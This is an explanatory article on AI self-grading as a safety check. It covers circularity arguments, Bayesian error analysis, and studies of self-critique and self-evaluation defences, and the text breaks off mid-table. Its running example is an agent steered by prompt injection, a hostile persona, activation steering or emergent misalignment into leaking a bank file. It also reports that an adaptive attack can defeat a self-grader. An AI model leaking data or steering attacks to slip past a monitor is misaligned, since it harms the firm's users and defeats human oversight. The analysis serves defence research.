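# Can a steered AI model grade its own actions? Self-critique and constitutional prompting as safety checks

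## Self-grading, rules in the prompt and steered models: the terms

Self-grading means that an AI model judges its own output or actions. Developers use it as a safety check on agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, a shell or a browser. Before the agent sends a message or runs a command, the surrounding software asks the model to criticise the step, check it against written rules, or just allow or block it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) mentions coding agents that review their own code changes, assistants that decide whether a proposed tool action is safe to run, and pipelines in which a model approves its own answers before users see them. Self-grading is appealing because the model already has the task in its context and the developer doesn't have to build a second system.

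A steered model is one whose behaviour an outside influence has moved away from what its user and developer want. An influence strong enough to produce a bad action may also make the verdict on that action more lenient. This is the circularity objection to self-grading. How far it applies depends a good deal on where in the system the influence enters and whether the grader (whatever gives the verdict) relies on that same part.

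### How an agent produces an action

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write this as P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. The software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each new token therefore depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model produced. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the context as this input sequence and the context window as the hard limit on its length.

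A language model produces text using two sets of numbers, its weights and its activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the intermediate values that the network computes from those weights as it processes a particular context. Jurafsky and Martin point out that writing a different prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the weights.

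A chat divides the context into turns. The system prompt comes first and holds the developer's standing instructions. User turns and assistant turns follow, and the model writes the assistant turns. The model receives all of this as one long sequence, with markers showing where each turn begins. The agent software puts the system prompt at the start of that sequence every time it runs the model.

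Tools turn the chat into an agent. *DUCTILE* (2026) adopts a short definition that has been gaining ground, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out the loop:

1. The application sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
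3. The application's own code runs the operation.
4. The application sends everything back to the model: the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result.
5. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools.

The model never executes anything. A proposed email is only text until other code sends it, so a check can go between steps 2 and 3. Developers can't add this check to every tool. For web search and a few others, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the developer usually learns of the call after it has finished.

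Step 4 creates a security risk because the result of a tool call, which may be a web page or a stranger's email, lands in the same context as the developer's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. A database engine can treat a customer's name only as data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

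### The supplier-email agent

Suppose a firm has an agent that summarises the week's emails from suppliers. It can read the inbox, open files and send mail. Its system prompt includes a rule against sending financial files outside the company. The agent reads the inbox and then issues a tool call to send a file of bank details to an outside address. The application holds the call before the file is sent, pending a judgement on whether to allow it.

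A model can grade its own actions in several ways. In self-critique, the model writes a criticism of its own output and may then revise it. For example, an agent might write that the attachment to its email breaks the rule on financial files, and replace the email with a plain summary. In self-review, the model gives a verdict or a score, such as "block" or a risk of 9 out of 10. Software can act on a score directly, but a critique is prose, and a model can write a strong one and still leave the email unchanged.

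Real systems often use the two in sequence. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a user, then scores its answer from 1 to 5 against each of a set of written principles. If any score falls below a threshold, set at 3 in the paper, the model criticises the answer and rewrites it. Otherwise it sends the answer unchanged. The scoring step saves computation and keeps the model from spoiling good answers, but it also means that an answer wrongly given high scores is never criticised or rewritten.

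In a self-report, the model answers questions about its own past conduct, state or character, and no particular action needs to be under review. For example, someone might ask the supplier-email agent whether it sent any files outside the firm, or whether it tends to obey instructions it finds in emails. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) distinguishes reports on traits, meaning behaviours a model has learned in training, from reports on its current internal states. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) ask about traits in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, where models place themselves between pairs such as good and evil or honest and dishonest, sometimes by picking a word and sometimes by giving a number. An honest answer could warn a developer about a model, but it would not settle whether the agent should send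 a particular email.

The model produces its verdict the same way it produces its action, by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin show how to turn a classification task into next-token prediction by putting the item and the question into the context and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. For the held email, these are P("allow" | context) and P("block" | context). Anything in the context, including the agent's own tool call, can shift these probabilities.

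It matters what the grader's context contains. Khullar and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. The model can rate the action in the same reply that proposes it, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a fresh context, which is a new conversation where the user presents the action without the history that produced it. They also separate on-policy grading, where the grader judges what it has just produced, from off-policy grading, where it judges what someone else produced. A developer can easily miss this distinction by testing a grader on a stored set of bad emails, which is an off-policy test, when the deployed agent will grade its own emails.

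Agent designs already use fresh contexts routinely, mostly for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes sub-agents that start with a clean context window, do one task and return a short summary, to keep the main agent's context from filling up. A grader can also run as a sub-agent with a fresh context.

### Rules in the weights and rules in the prompt

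The rule about financial files could reach the model through training or through its prompt, and the word "constitution" is used for both. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and priorities the company wants the model to have. Anthropic uses it at various stages of training, a practice that grew out of its earlier Constitutional AI method. Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible responses, and later models are trained on the results. A model trained this way does not need the text in its prompt when it acts. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of the document before Anthropic published it, although it was not part of the system prompt. The document was over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of that prompt.

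In constitutional prompting, the developer places written principles in the model's context, and the model applies them while acting or judging. Its weights don't change. Bell and colleagues pass the entire set of principles to the model at each stage. The practical advantage, according to *MAC* (2026), is that people can inspect, change and audit such rules without retraining anything. For example, a firm that adds a new supplier portal can put a rule about it into force the same day.

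Training rules into a model is slower than putting them in the prompt, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn them. When OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a comparable public document, in October 2026, the company acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. But the model must weigh a rule in the prompt against all the other text in its context, including any text that someone has planted. A new copy of the model also keeps its trained dispositions, because they are stored in the weights, but it has a prompted rule only if someone pastes the rule in again.

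### Four ways to steer the agent

Nothing so far explains why the supplier-email agent wanted to send the bank file. Four different histories could end in the same tool call.

In the first case, one of the emails contained planted text that redirected the agent. This is called prompt injection, where instructions hidden in material an agent reads draw it away from the user's task. An attacker can do this by sending an email, without any other access to the firm's systems.

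Somebody with access to the agent's settings may instead have written a hostile persona into its instructions, so that it plays a character with no regard for the firm's interests. Researchers often assign personas through the system prompt; *Persona Non Grata* (2026) does this with a short personality description. The agent's instructions then contain both the persona and the rule against sending financial files.

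The persona could also come from activation steering instead of text. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it runs, which changes what it writes. An activation vector h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction, representing some topic or trait, and α sets the strength. Only someone who controls the machine running the model can do this. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steer the model at every token it generates, so if it stops to reconsider, the same steering also affects its reconsideration.

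Finally, someone may have altered the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples. They may have meant no harm. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code, can lead to broad harmful behaviour, called emergent misalignment, so the agent could steal bank details without anyone having trained it to.

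These cases differ in where the influence is applied rather than in its content. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning as three ways of giving a model the same kinds of persona. For a safety check, though, it matters a lot where the influence is applied.

| How the agent was steered | What this alters | Still active while the model grades in the same conversation? | Does it affect a fresh copy too? |
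|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in an email | The context, through a tool result | Yes, while the email stays in the context | Only if the copy also reads the planted text |
| Hostile persona in the instructions | The context, through the system prompt | Yes; the software includes the system prompt every time | Only if the copy runs under the same system prompt |
| Altered activations | The values computed while the model runs; the weights stay as they were | Yes, unless the operator switches the steering off | Only if the operator steers the copy as well |
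| Altered weights | The model itself | Yes | Yes, every copy with those weights |

"Active" in the table means that an influence is present during grading. It may still not change the verdict, and experiments would have to measure how often it has no effect.

The entry for planted text also has an exception, because long-running agents sometimes compress their context to save space. Anthropic describes a light form of this that deletes old tool results. If it deletes the planted email, the text that steered the agent is no longer in the context when the model grades. But the agent's own turns remain, and they may repeat what the email asked for.

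The fresh copy's protection against planted text depends on what the developer shows it. A grader that sees only the proposed email and the firm's rules doesn't see the attacker's words, unless the agent has copied them into the email. But it may also lack information it needs, such as whether the outside address belongs to the firm's accountants. Showing it the inbox would settle that question but also expose it to the planted text. If the model's weights have been altered, limiting what the grader sees doesn't remove the alteration, because a fresh copy runs on the same weights.

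### Counting the errors

Suppose the supplier-email agent runs 200 times and proposes one action each time. In 40 of those runs, an attacker has planted text in the inbox. In 20 of those 40 runs, the agent follows the planted text and proposes to send the bank file. The other 180 proposed actions are safe. A grader then flags 15 of the 20 unsafe actions and 9 of the 180 safe ones.

The catch rate is the share of unsafe actions that the grader flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that it flags, here 9 out of 180, or 5%. Whether a 5% false alarm rate is tolerable depends largely on how rare unsafe actions are. If only 20 of 10,000 actions were unsafe, a grader with the same two rates would catch 15 of them and raise 499 false alarms, and the people reviewing its flags would soon stop reading them carefully.

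The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If every flag stops the action, 5 of the 40 attacks succeed, a rate of 12.5%. Without the grader, the rate would have been 50%. The rate depends on both how well the agent resists attacks and how well the grader catches the attacks the agent falls for. An agent that fell for only 5 of the 40 attacks would also have a rate of 12.5% without a grader.

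When the grader gives scores instead of verdicts, someone must choose the threshold above which an action is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe actions but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe action gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. A perfect grader has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5.

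Suppose a grader gives three unsafe actions risk scores of 9, 7 and 4, and four safe actions scores of 5, 3, 2 and 2. The unsafe action scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe action, the exception being the 4 against the 5, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. If the firm blocks everything at 6 or above, it catches two of the three unsafe actions and blocks no safe ones. If the grader then becomes more lenient and takes two points off every score, the order of the scores stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.92, but the firm catches only one of the three unsafe actions at the same threshold.

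## The circularity objection, premise by premise

A grader that takes two points off every score still ranks unsafe actions above safe ones. The circularity objection is about worse damage than that, where the verdict stops depending on whether the action is safe. The supplier-email agent has proposed to send the bank file and now has to grade its own proposal. The argument against relying on that grade runs as follows:

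1. A "safe" verdict is evidence of safety only if the grader would probably have flagged an unsafe action.
2. Whatever steered the model into proposing the action also acts on the model while it grades.
3. A grader under that influence passes unsafe actions about as often as safe ones.
4. So the verdict is no evidence of safety in the very cases for which the firm added the check.

The objection has a strong form and a weak form, which people often confuse. In the strong form, a model's grade of its own action is never evidence. In the weak form, self-grading cannot establish its own reliability, so someone else has to measure how often the grader catches unsafe actions. A firm can accept the weak form and still use self-grading if it takes that measurement. If the strong form were true, measuring would be pointless because the result would be known in advance. The strong form is also a much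 broader claim, so it is refuted if the model still flags a fair share of its unsafe actions under even one kind of steering.

### Reid, Alston and vouching for oneself

The weak form appears in the work of Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Any proof that human reasoning is reliable would itself rely on reasoning, and Reid thought attempting one was as ridiculous as settling whether a man is honest by asking him. The man would say yes whether or not he was honest, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains.

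Descartes worried that some malignant being might have given him deceptive faculties, and he tried to remove the worry by proving that a non-deceiving God exists. Reid objected that deceptive faculties could have misled Descartes in that proof too. Alston (1985), in *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, quotes Reid's complaint that all such reasoning in defence of our faculties amounts to "taking their own testimony for their veracity".

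The American philosopher William Alston named the problem epistemic circularity. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), he imagines someone defending sense perception by its track record. You believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I check, and there is one, so we count one true belief. Suppose 97% of a large sample of such beliefs turn out to be true. Every check was another act of perception. A camera wouldn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Nobody could reasonably accept the argument's premises without already trusting perception in practice. That makes the argument epistemically circular, though not logically circular, since no premise states that perception is reliable.

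Alston argued that this circularity does not by itself stop the argument from justifying its conclusion, as long as people can be justified in believing what they see without first having to justify the reliability of sight. But the argument cannot persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because that person won't accept the premises. He later conceded, in a passage the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that the same defence is open to crystal-ball gazing, because if gazing is reliable, its track record can show that it is. The argument therefore doesn't help anyone tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, which is what a firm choosing a safety check is trying to do.

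Jonathan Vogel's example of a fuel gauge is closer to the firm's position. Roxanne believes whatever her gauge shows, without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time she looks, she concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and notes that the gauge was right again. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. A gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record. A firm makes the same mistake when it counts as safe every action its agent cleared, then cites the count as proof that the check works.

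Alston calls perception a basic source, meaning that any otherwise good argument for its reliability must draw on perception somewhere. The model's verdicts are not a basic source for the firm, because an employee can open the attachment, look up the outside address and decide without consulting the model. For a safety check, then, the weak form amounts to practical advice about where to look for evidence. That advice becomes pressing once the firm has a specific reason to suspect its agent. Asking the agent for more verdicts can't remove the suspicion, just as someone who doubts their own colour vision can't remove the doubt by looking at more colours.

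### What a verdict is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a verdict should change the firm's estimate. Write u for the share of proposed actions that are unsafe, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate. Then:

P(unsafe | "safe" verdict) = u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

P(unsafe | flag) = uc / [uc + (1 − u)f]

Suppose that 5% of actions are unsafe and the grader's false alarm rate is 2%. Out of 1,000 actions, 50 are unsafe and 950 are safe. The grader wrongly flags 19 of the safe actions and clears the other 931. How many of the 50 unsafe actions it flags depends on its catch rate.

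| Catch rate | Unsafe actions among those cleared | Chance of an unsafe action after "safe" | Unsafe actions among those flagged | Chance of an unsafe action after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 936 | 0.5% | 45 of 64 | 70% |
| 20% | 40 of 971 | 4.1% | 10 of 29 | 34% |
| 2% | 49 of 980 | 5% | 1 of 20 | 5% |

The bottom row shows the strong form of the objection, where the grader flags unsafe and safe actions at the same rate. The chance that an action is unsafe therefore stays at 5% whether or not the grader flags it.

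The middle row shows that the argument's first premise is slightly wrong. A grader with a 20% catch rate would probably not have flagged an unsafe action, yet its clearance still lowers the chance that the action is unsafe from 5% to 4.1%. A clearance is evidence whenever the catch rate exceeds the false alarm rate, even if the catch rate is well below half, though a drop of less than one percentage point is little to base a decision on. Philosophers have a stricter version of this premise, the sensitivity condition, under which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Believing a guru who vouches for himself fails this condition, because he would call himself reliable even if he weren't. Bayes' rule instead treats the strength of evidence as a matter of degree.

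Catch rates near 20% occur even without steering. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, GPT-4o judged other models' responses and caught about 22% of the unsafe ones, with an overall accuracy of about 50%. The paper describes precision on this task as low too, meaning that many flags are false, so the 34% in the table would not apply to that judge. But its clearances would be about as uninformative as those in the middle row.

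In that row, a flag is far more informative than a clearance. A flag raises the probability that an action is unsafe from 5% to about 34%. It multiplies the odds that the action is unsafe by c/f, which is 10 here because the grader is ten times as likely to flag an unsafe action as a safe one. A clearance multiplies those odds by (1 − c)/(1 − f), about 0.82, because a grader that rarely flags anything clears most actions, whether safe or unsafe.

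So a model's admission of fault can be informative even when its approval of its own action is not. Reid's man would say he was honest whether or not he was, but if he said he was a liar, it would be worth finding out why. Alston makes a related point about human faculties, which could have produced evidence of their own unreliability. For example, people might have remembered discovering truths which imply that memory misleads. The fact that this hasn't happened doesn't prove that memory is reliable, but it removes one possible argument that it isn't.

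Leniency can make a flag more informative. If the influence makes the grader readier to approve everything, false alarms should fall along with catches. With a catch rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 0.2%, a flag raises the chance that an action is unsafe to 84%, while a clearance still leaves it at about 4%. An attacker who could make the grader flag harmless actions would make flags less informative, and might tempt the firm to switch the check off.

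A single overall catch rate can also hide the failure the objection predicts. Suppose 40 of the 50 unsafe actions are ordinary mistakes and 10 come from planted text, and the grader catches 90% of the mistakes but only 2% of the attacks. Its overall catch rate is 72%. A "safe" verdict cuts the chance of an ordinary mistake from 4% to 0.4%, but leaves the chance of an attack at about 1%. The grader is still worth having, but the objection's conclusion holds for attacks, because a "safe" verdict gives almost no information about them.

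### Whether the influence reaches the grading

The claim that steering also acts on the grading doesn't follow from the fact that one model does both jobs, since an influence may affect one role and not the other. The planted email contains a request for the bank file, but it may contain nothing about how to answer a question on safety. That question comes from the firm's own software, which may restate the rule on financial files next to it. A model that treated the planted request as part of its task could still answer "block" when the task changes to judging.

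How often this happens has to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt that it happens reliably. An attacker who knows about the check can try to influence the verdict as well as the action. The model may also be lenient without the attacker's influence. Khullar and colleagues found that models often judge an action more leniently in the conversation that produced it than in a fresh context. Some of the leniency therefore has a source other than outside influence, contrary to the premise.

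### Whether judging is easier than doing

Even if the influence does reach the grading, unsafe actions won't necessarily pass about as often as safe ones, because judging may be easier than doing. The agent proposed the email while working through an inbox, and nothing required it to compare each step with the rules. The grader only has to answer one question about one action.

This advantage depends on the action. It is probably large when the model attaches a forbidden file to an email and the rule names that kind of file. It may disappear when the danger depends on a fact the grader doesn't have, such as who owns the outside address. It can reverse for software, because a subtle security hole is often easier to write than to find.

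A toy calculation separates leniency from blindness. The log-odds of "block" are the natural logarithm of P("block") divided by P("allow"). Imagine a steering influence that subtracts 3 from the log-odds for every action:

| Action | Chance of "block" before steering | Chance of "block" under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Flagrantly unsafe | 98% | 73% |
| Unsafe but borderline | 73% | 12% |
| Safe | 2% | 0.1% |

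The influence acts on every verdict, but the grader still blocks most of the flagrant cases. The influence harms the verdicts on borderline cases. If it subtracted 10 instead of 3, the grader would block even the flagrant action only about once in 400 times. The check would then be useless in practice, even though the order of the actions would be the same.

Real influences may not shift all ratings equally. Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution, the implicit framing of an action as the model's own, inflates ratings more for bad actions than for good ones. This narrows the gap between the two groups' ratings, which is worse than a uniform shift and closer to what the objection assumes. But the premise holds fully only if the influence erases the difference between ratings of safe and unsafe actions, or moves every rating past the threshold.

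### Correcting a biased grader from outside

The best reply to the objection's conclusion is that a biased verdict can still be evidence for someone who has measured the bias. If a firm knows that its grader takes two points off every risk score, it can lower its threshold from 6 to 4 and catch the same actions as before.

No threshold can correct for the bias if the grader has stopped ranking unsafe actions above safe ones. A single threshold also fails if the size of the bias varies, for example if one planted email lowers the score by two points and another lowers it by six. The firm also has to learn the size of the bias from a source other than the grader, so the weak form of the objection applies again.

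The grader's own log won't supply it. Take two firms that each see 29 flags in 1,000 actions:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions proposed | 50 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 90% |
| Unsafe actions flagged | 10 | 9 |
| Safe actions flagged | 19 | 20 |
| Total flags | 29 | 29 |
| Unsafe actions cleared | 40 | 1 |

Firm A has a poor grader and a dangerous agent, and Firm B has a good grader and a fairly safe agent. Their logs look the same. Even if both firms investigate every flag by hand, one finds 10 real problems and the other finds 9. The difference is in the 971 actions that each grader cleared. If employees at each firm examined 100 of those at random, Firm A should expect to find about four unsafe actions, and Firm B would most likely find none. If Firm A reviewed only the flags, as would be natural, it would go on believing that its check works.

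Asking the grader again doesn't settle the matter either. Alvin Goldman, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in connection with the sensitivity condition, considered what would happen if human vision were unreliable. People would notice random errors because they would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs, but systematic errors would give no such warning. Similarly, a grader that errs at random will give contradictory verdicts when the firm repeats the question, but steering tends to push verdicts the same way each time. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence that nobody has steered the grader.

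The firm could instead test the grader on actions the firm already knows are unsafe, but a small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the grader catches 18 out of 20, the measured catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. If 5% of all actions are unsafe and the grader wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the chance that a cleared action is unsafe could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 1.7%.

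The choice of test cases matters more than their number. Khullar and colleagues warn that off-policy tests can make a grader look more reliable than it is on its own fresh actions. A useful test would have the agent produce the actions itself, use the same grading arrangement as the deployed system, and include steering, so the firm has to steer its own agent on purpose. The resulting catch rate applies to influences like the ones the firm tried, and an attacker can look for others.

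### Three thought experiments

Imagine first that the firm gives the proposed email to **a copy of the model that never saw the planted text**. The copy sees only the action and the firm's rules, so once those are fixed, the planted text makes no difference to the verdict:

P(verdict | action, rules, planted text) = P(verdict | action, rules)

The argument's second premise is false in this case because the influence that steered the agent is absent, even though the same model is in a sense grading itself. The strong form of the argument makes a claim about every self-grade, so this one case is enough to refute it.

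The copy can still be wrong. If this model generally mistakes a lookalike address for the accountants' real one, the agent and the copy will both make that mistake, even without a shared influence. The attacker may also have shaped the action, for example by getting the agent to include a plausible business reason in the email. Both problems lower the catch rate, but they are ordinary weaknesses of a grader that the firm can measure on a set of test emails.

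If the grader is **a copy under the same activation steering**, the second premise is true, because a fresh context does not protect the grader from the steering. Whether the third premise is true depends on what the steering direction represents.

A direction that makes the model more agreeable could lead the agent to grant an odd request and the grader to answer "allow", since approval is the agreeable answer. A direction that makes it more distrustful could lead the agent to send company files to an outsider because it treats management as crooked, but then lead the grader to flag nearly everything, including the leak. Steering can therefore make the grader excuse the agent's action or condemn it, so knowing that the grader is steered too is not enough to predict its verdict. The operator could switch the steering off for the grading copy, but only after learning that the model is steered,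 which is the problem the check was meant to reveal.

The hardest case for self-grading is a model trained to treat leaks as acceptable. Every copy has the altered weights, so each one consistently rates an email that leaks information as acceptable, whatever the context. The circularity objection seems to hold completely in this case.

It holds for that question, at least, but the firm could instead ask whether the email sends a financial file to an address outside the company. The training changed how the model evaluates leaks, but it may not have changed the model's ability to recognise one. There is no obvious reason why treating leaks as acceptable would make the model misreport them. If the model answers yes, a few lines of ordinary code can apply the firm's rule and block the email, so the standard doesn't come from the model.

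Reid distinguished false testimony, which is a lie, from wrong judgement, which is only an error, and that distinction applies here. His comparison with a man who vouches for his own honesty works because a dishonest man will lie about being honest, but a man who sees nothing wrong with stealing might freely admit to it. Something similar seems possible with models. Vaugrante and colleagues found that emergently misaligned models show some awareness of their own behaviour, so altered weights need not stop a model from reporting what it does.

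Reid's comparison would, however, exactly fit a model that someone had trained both to leak and to hide the leaks. Its descriptions would be as unreliable as its evaluations. The firm couldn't distinguish the two models by asking whether the email is acceptable, because both would give the same answer. It might distinguish them by asking questions of fact, if it already knows some of the answers.

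## What self-critique catches when the critic is not steered

A model trained both to leak files and to hide the leaks is about the worst possible critic. Self-critique is most likely to work in an ordinary model that nobody has tampered with and that only has to respond to the request for criticism. If it did badly there, there would be no need to test it under steering.

### The critique loop in Constitutional AI

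Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out the best-known critique loop. They started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful and nothing else, so it would generally do as it was told. The loop runs as follows:

1. The model receives a request meant to draw out harmful behaviour, and drafts a response.
2. The software picks one of 16 written principles at random.
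3. The software asks the model what is wrong with the draft under that principle, and the model writes a critique.
4. The software asks for a rewrite that removes the harm, and the model writes a revision.
5. The revision replaces the draft and the loop goes back to step 2, until there are four revisions.

In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model's draft recommends an app, its critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and its revision advises against it. Bai and colleagues left out the critiques and paired requests with revisions. They built these pairs from about 183,000 requests and fine-tuned a pretrained model on them, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep the new model useful. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning, with a model choosing the less harmful of two responses according to a principle.

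The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. A separate model, trained on human judgements, scored each further revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for the revision directly, with no critique. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. They also found that many critiques from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were usually an improvement anyway, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the instruction to remove harm.

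Success in training doesn't show that the same loop would work as a live check. In the loop, the model is told to find what is harmful in each draft, whether or not anything is, and then rewrites every draft. Because the loop doesn't sort drafts into safe and unsafe, it has no catch rate or false alarm rate. Training can also work despite some mistakes. If one revision in ten were still harmful, the new model could learn the general pattern from the other nine, and the developers could test it before release. If a live check misses one bad email in ten, that email goes out with the bank details before anyone can correct the mistake.

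*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on self-correction, points out that the model was not asked for harmless responses when it wrote its first drafts. Some of the gain may therefore come from stating that requirement for the first time in the critique. The supplier-email agent already has the rule on financial files in its system prompt, so a critique that repeats the rule adds less.

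### Why judging can be easier than generating

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that recognising errors can be easier than avoiding them. They are responding to the objection that a model that understands a flaw could perhaps have avoided it. For example, in one of their test tasks, the model gets a logical formula made of many clauses and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding such an assignment can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses, and pointing to one clause that fails is a complete criticism.

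In their main experiments, Saunders and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise short texts and to criticise the summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. When someone had deliberately written a subtle flaw into a summary, people found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. As models got larger, their summaries became harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster.

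People usually don't read the critique when an agent checks its own actions, so a second set of measurements is more relevant. Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to write an answer, to tell whether an answer has a flaw, and to describe the flaw. They had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them using either the model's own estimate of which was flawed or the seriousness of its criticisms. People or an answer key decided which criticisms were valid. If the chosen answer is better on average than a random one, the model's judgement contains information that the model did not use when writing.

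Both methods of choosing generally gave better answers, except where the model couldn't do the task at all. The critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension, but the model's bare estimate worked better on the summaries and the logical formulas, so the model could apparently detect flaws that it didn't express. A risk score might therefore catch a bad email even when the same model can't write a convincing criticism of it, and a developer who asks only for written criticism would miss that email.

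Saunders and colleagues expect that for some questions, such as how to solve climate change, evaluating an answer may be no simpler than producing it. In their work, something outside the model also threw out invalid critiques, and a live check has no such filter.

### Screening responses with a fresh call

Harmful text is relatively easy for a model to judge. Bai and colleagues report that by 2022 models could pick the better of two responses well over 90% of the time, on 221 pairs that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Two early defences used this ability to filter text. Both used models that are now long outdated, and both sent the text to be judged in a fresh call instead of continuing the conversation.

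In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They produced the harmful responses with known techniques for getting past safety training. A new model instance then saw only the response, not the hostile request, and had to say whether the response was harmful.

GPT-3.5 caught 98% of its own harmful responses and raised no false alarms. Llama 2 also caught 98% of its own, with a false alarm rate of 9%, when the question of whether the text was harmful came after the text. When the question came first, its false alarm rate rose to 42%, and it flagged instructions for opening a spreadsheet as harmful. It was also much worse at judging GPT-3.5's harmless responses, wrongly flagging 38% of them even when the question came last.

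Phute and colleagues conclude that the filter cuts attack success to virtually zero, but samples of 50 are weak support for that claim. Catching 49 out of 50 is compatible with an actual catch rate as low as about 89%, and zero false alarms in 50 is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. For Llama 2, the researchers also hand-picked explicitly harmful responses, so its filter was tested on few borderline cases.

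Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, varied what the grader was shown. They took 100 harmful requests and added attack text that tends to make a model comply. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 95% of the time against Vicuna-7B, an open model, and 45% against Llama 2. A separate call then classified the request, the response or both as safe or unsafe. The table gives their results for Vicuna grading itself, next to those of Phute and colleagues.

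| Check | What the fresh call sees | Does it see the hostile request? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phute and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | The response | No | Catches 98% of harmful responses |
| Brown and colleagues, request only | The request | Yes | Attack success falls from 95% to 0% |
| Brown and colleagues, response only | The response | No | Attack success falls from 95% to 0% |
| Brown and colleagues, both | The request and the response | Yes | Attack success falls from 95% to 3% |

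The setups in which the grader sees the hostile request are the most relevant to the circularity objection. The grader ran on the same weights as Vicuna and had the text that made Vicuna comply in its context, yet it still answered "unsafe". Brown and colleagues conclude that these attacks make a model write harmful text without damaging its ability to recognise such text. If so, an influence can be present during grading without making the verdict lenient.

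Part of this success may come from graders flagging harmful requests because they had attack text attached, whether or not the graders had judged their content. When the researchers appended attack text to harmless requests, GPT-4 flagged 68% of them, and Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged all of them. Without the attack text, the same graders flagged at most 2% of harmless requests. This concern largely does not apply to the response-only check, because the attack text was in the request, which the grader never saw.

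Defences that stop a fixed set of attacks do worse once the attacker adapts to them. When Brown and colleagues aimed an attack at the response-only grader as well as at Vicuna, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 67%.

Most of the harmful text in these tests could be recognized as harmful just by reading it. An email with an attachment rarely looks harmful, even when it is, so the catch rates probably overstate how well the same graders would catch an agent's harmful actions.

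### Reasoning errors and outside feedback

Self-critique did much worse on problems with a right answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The models got no outside information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
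|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B), school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

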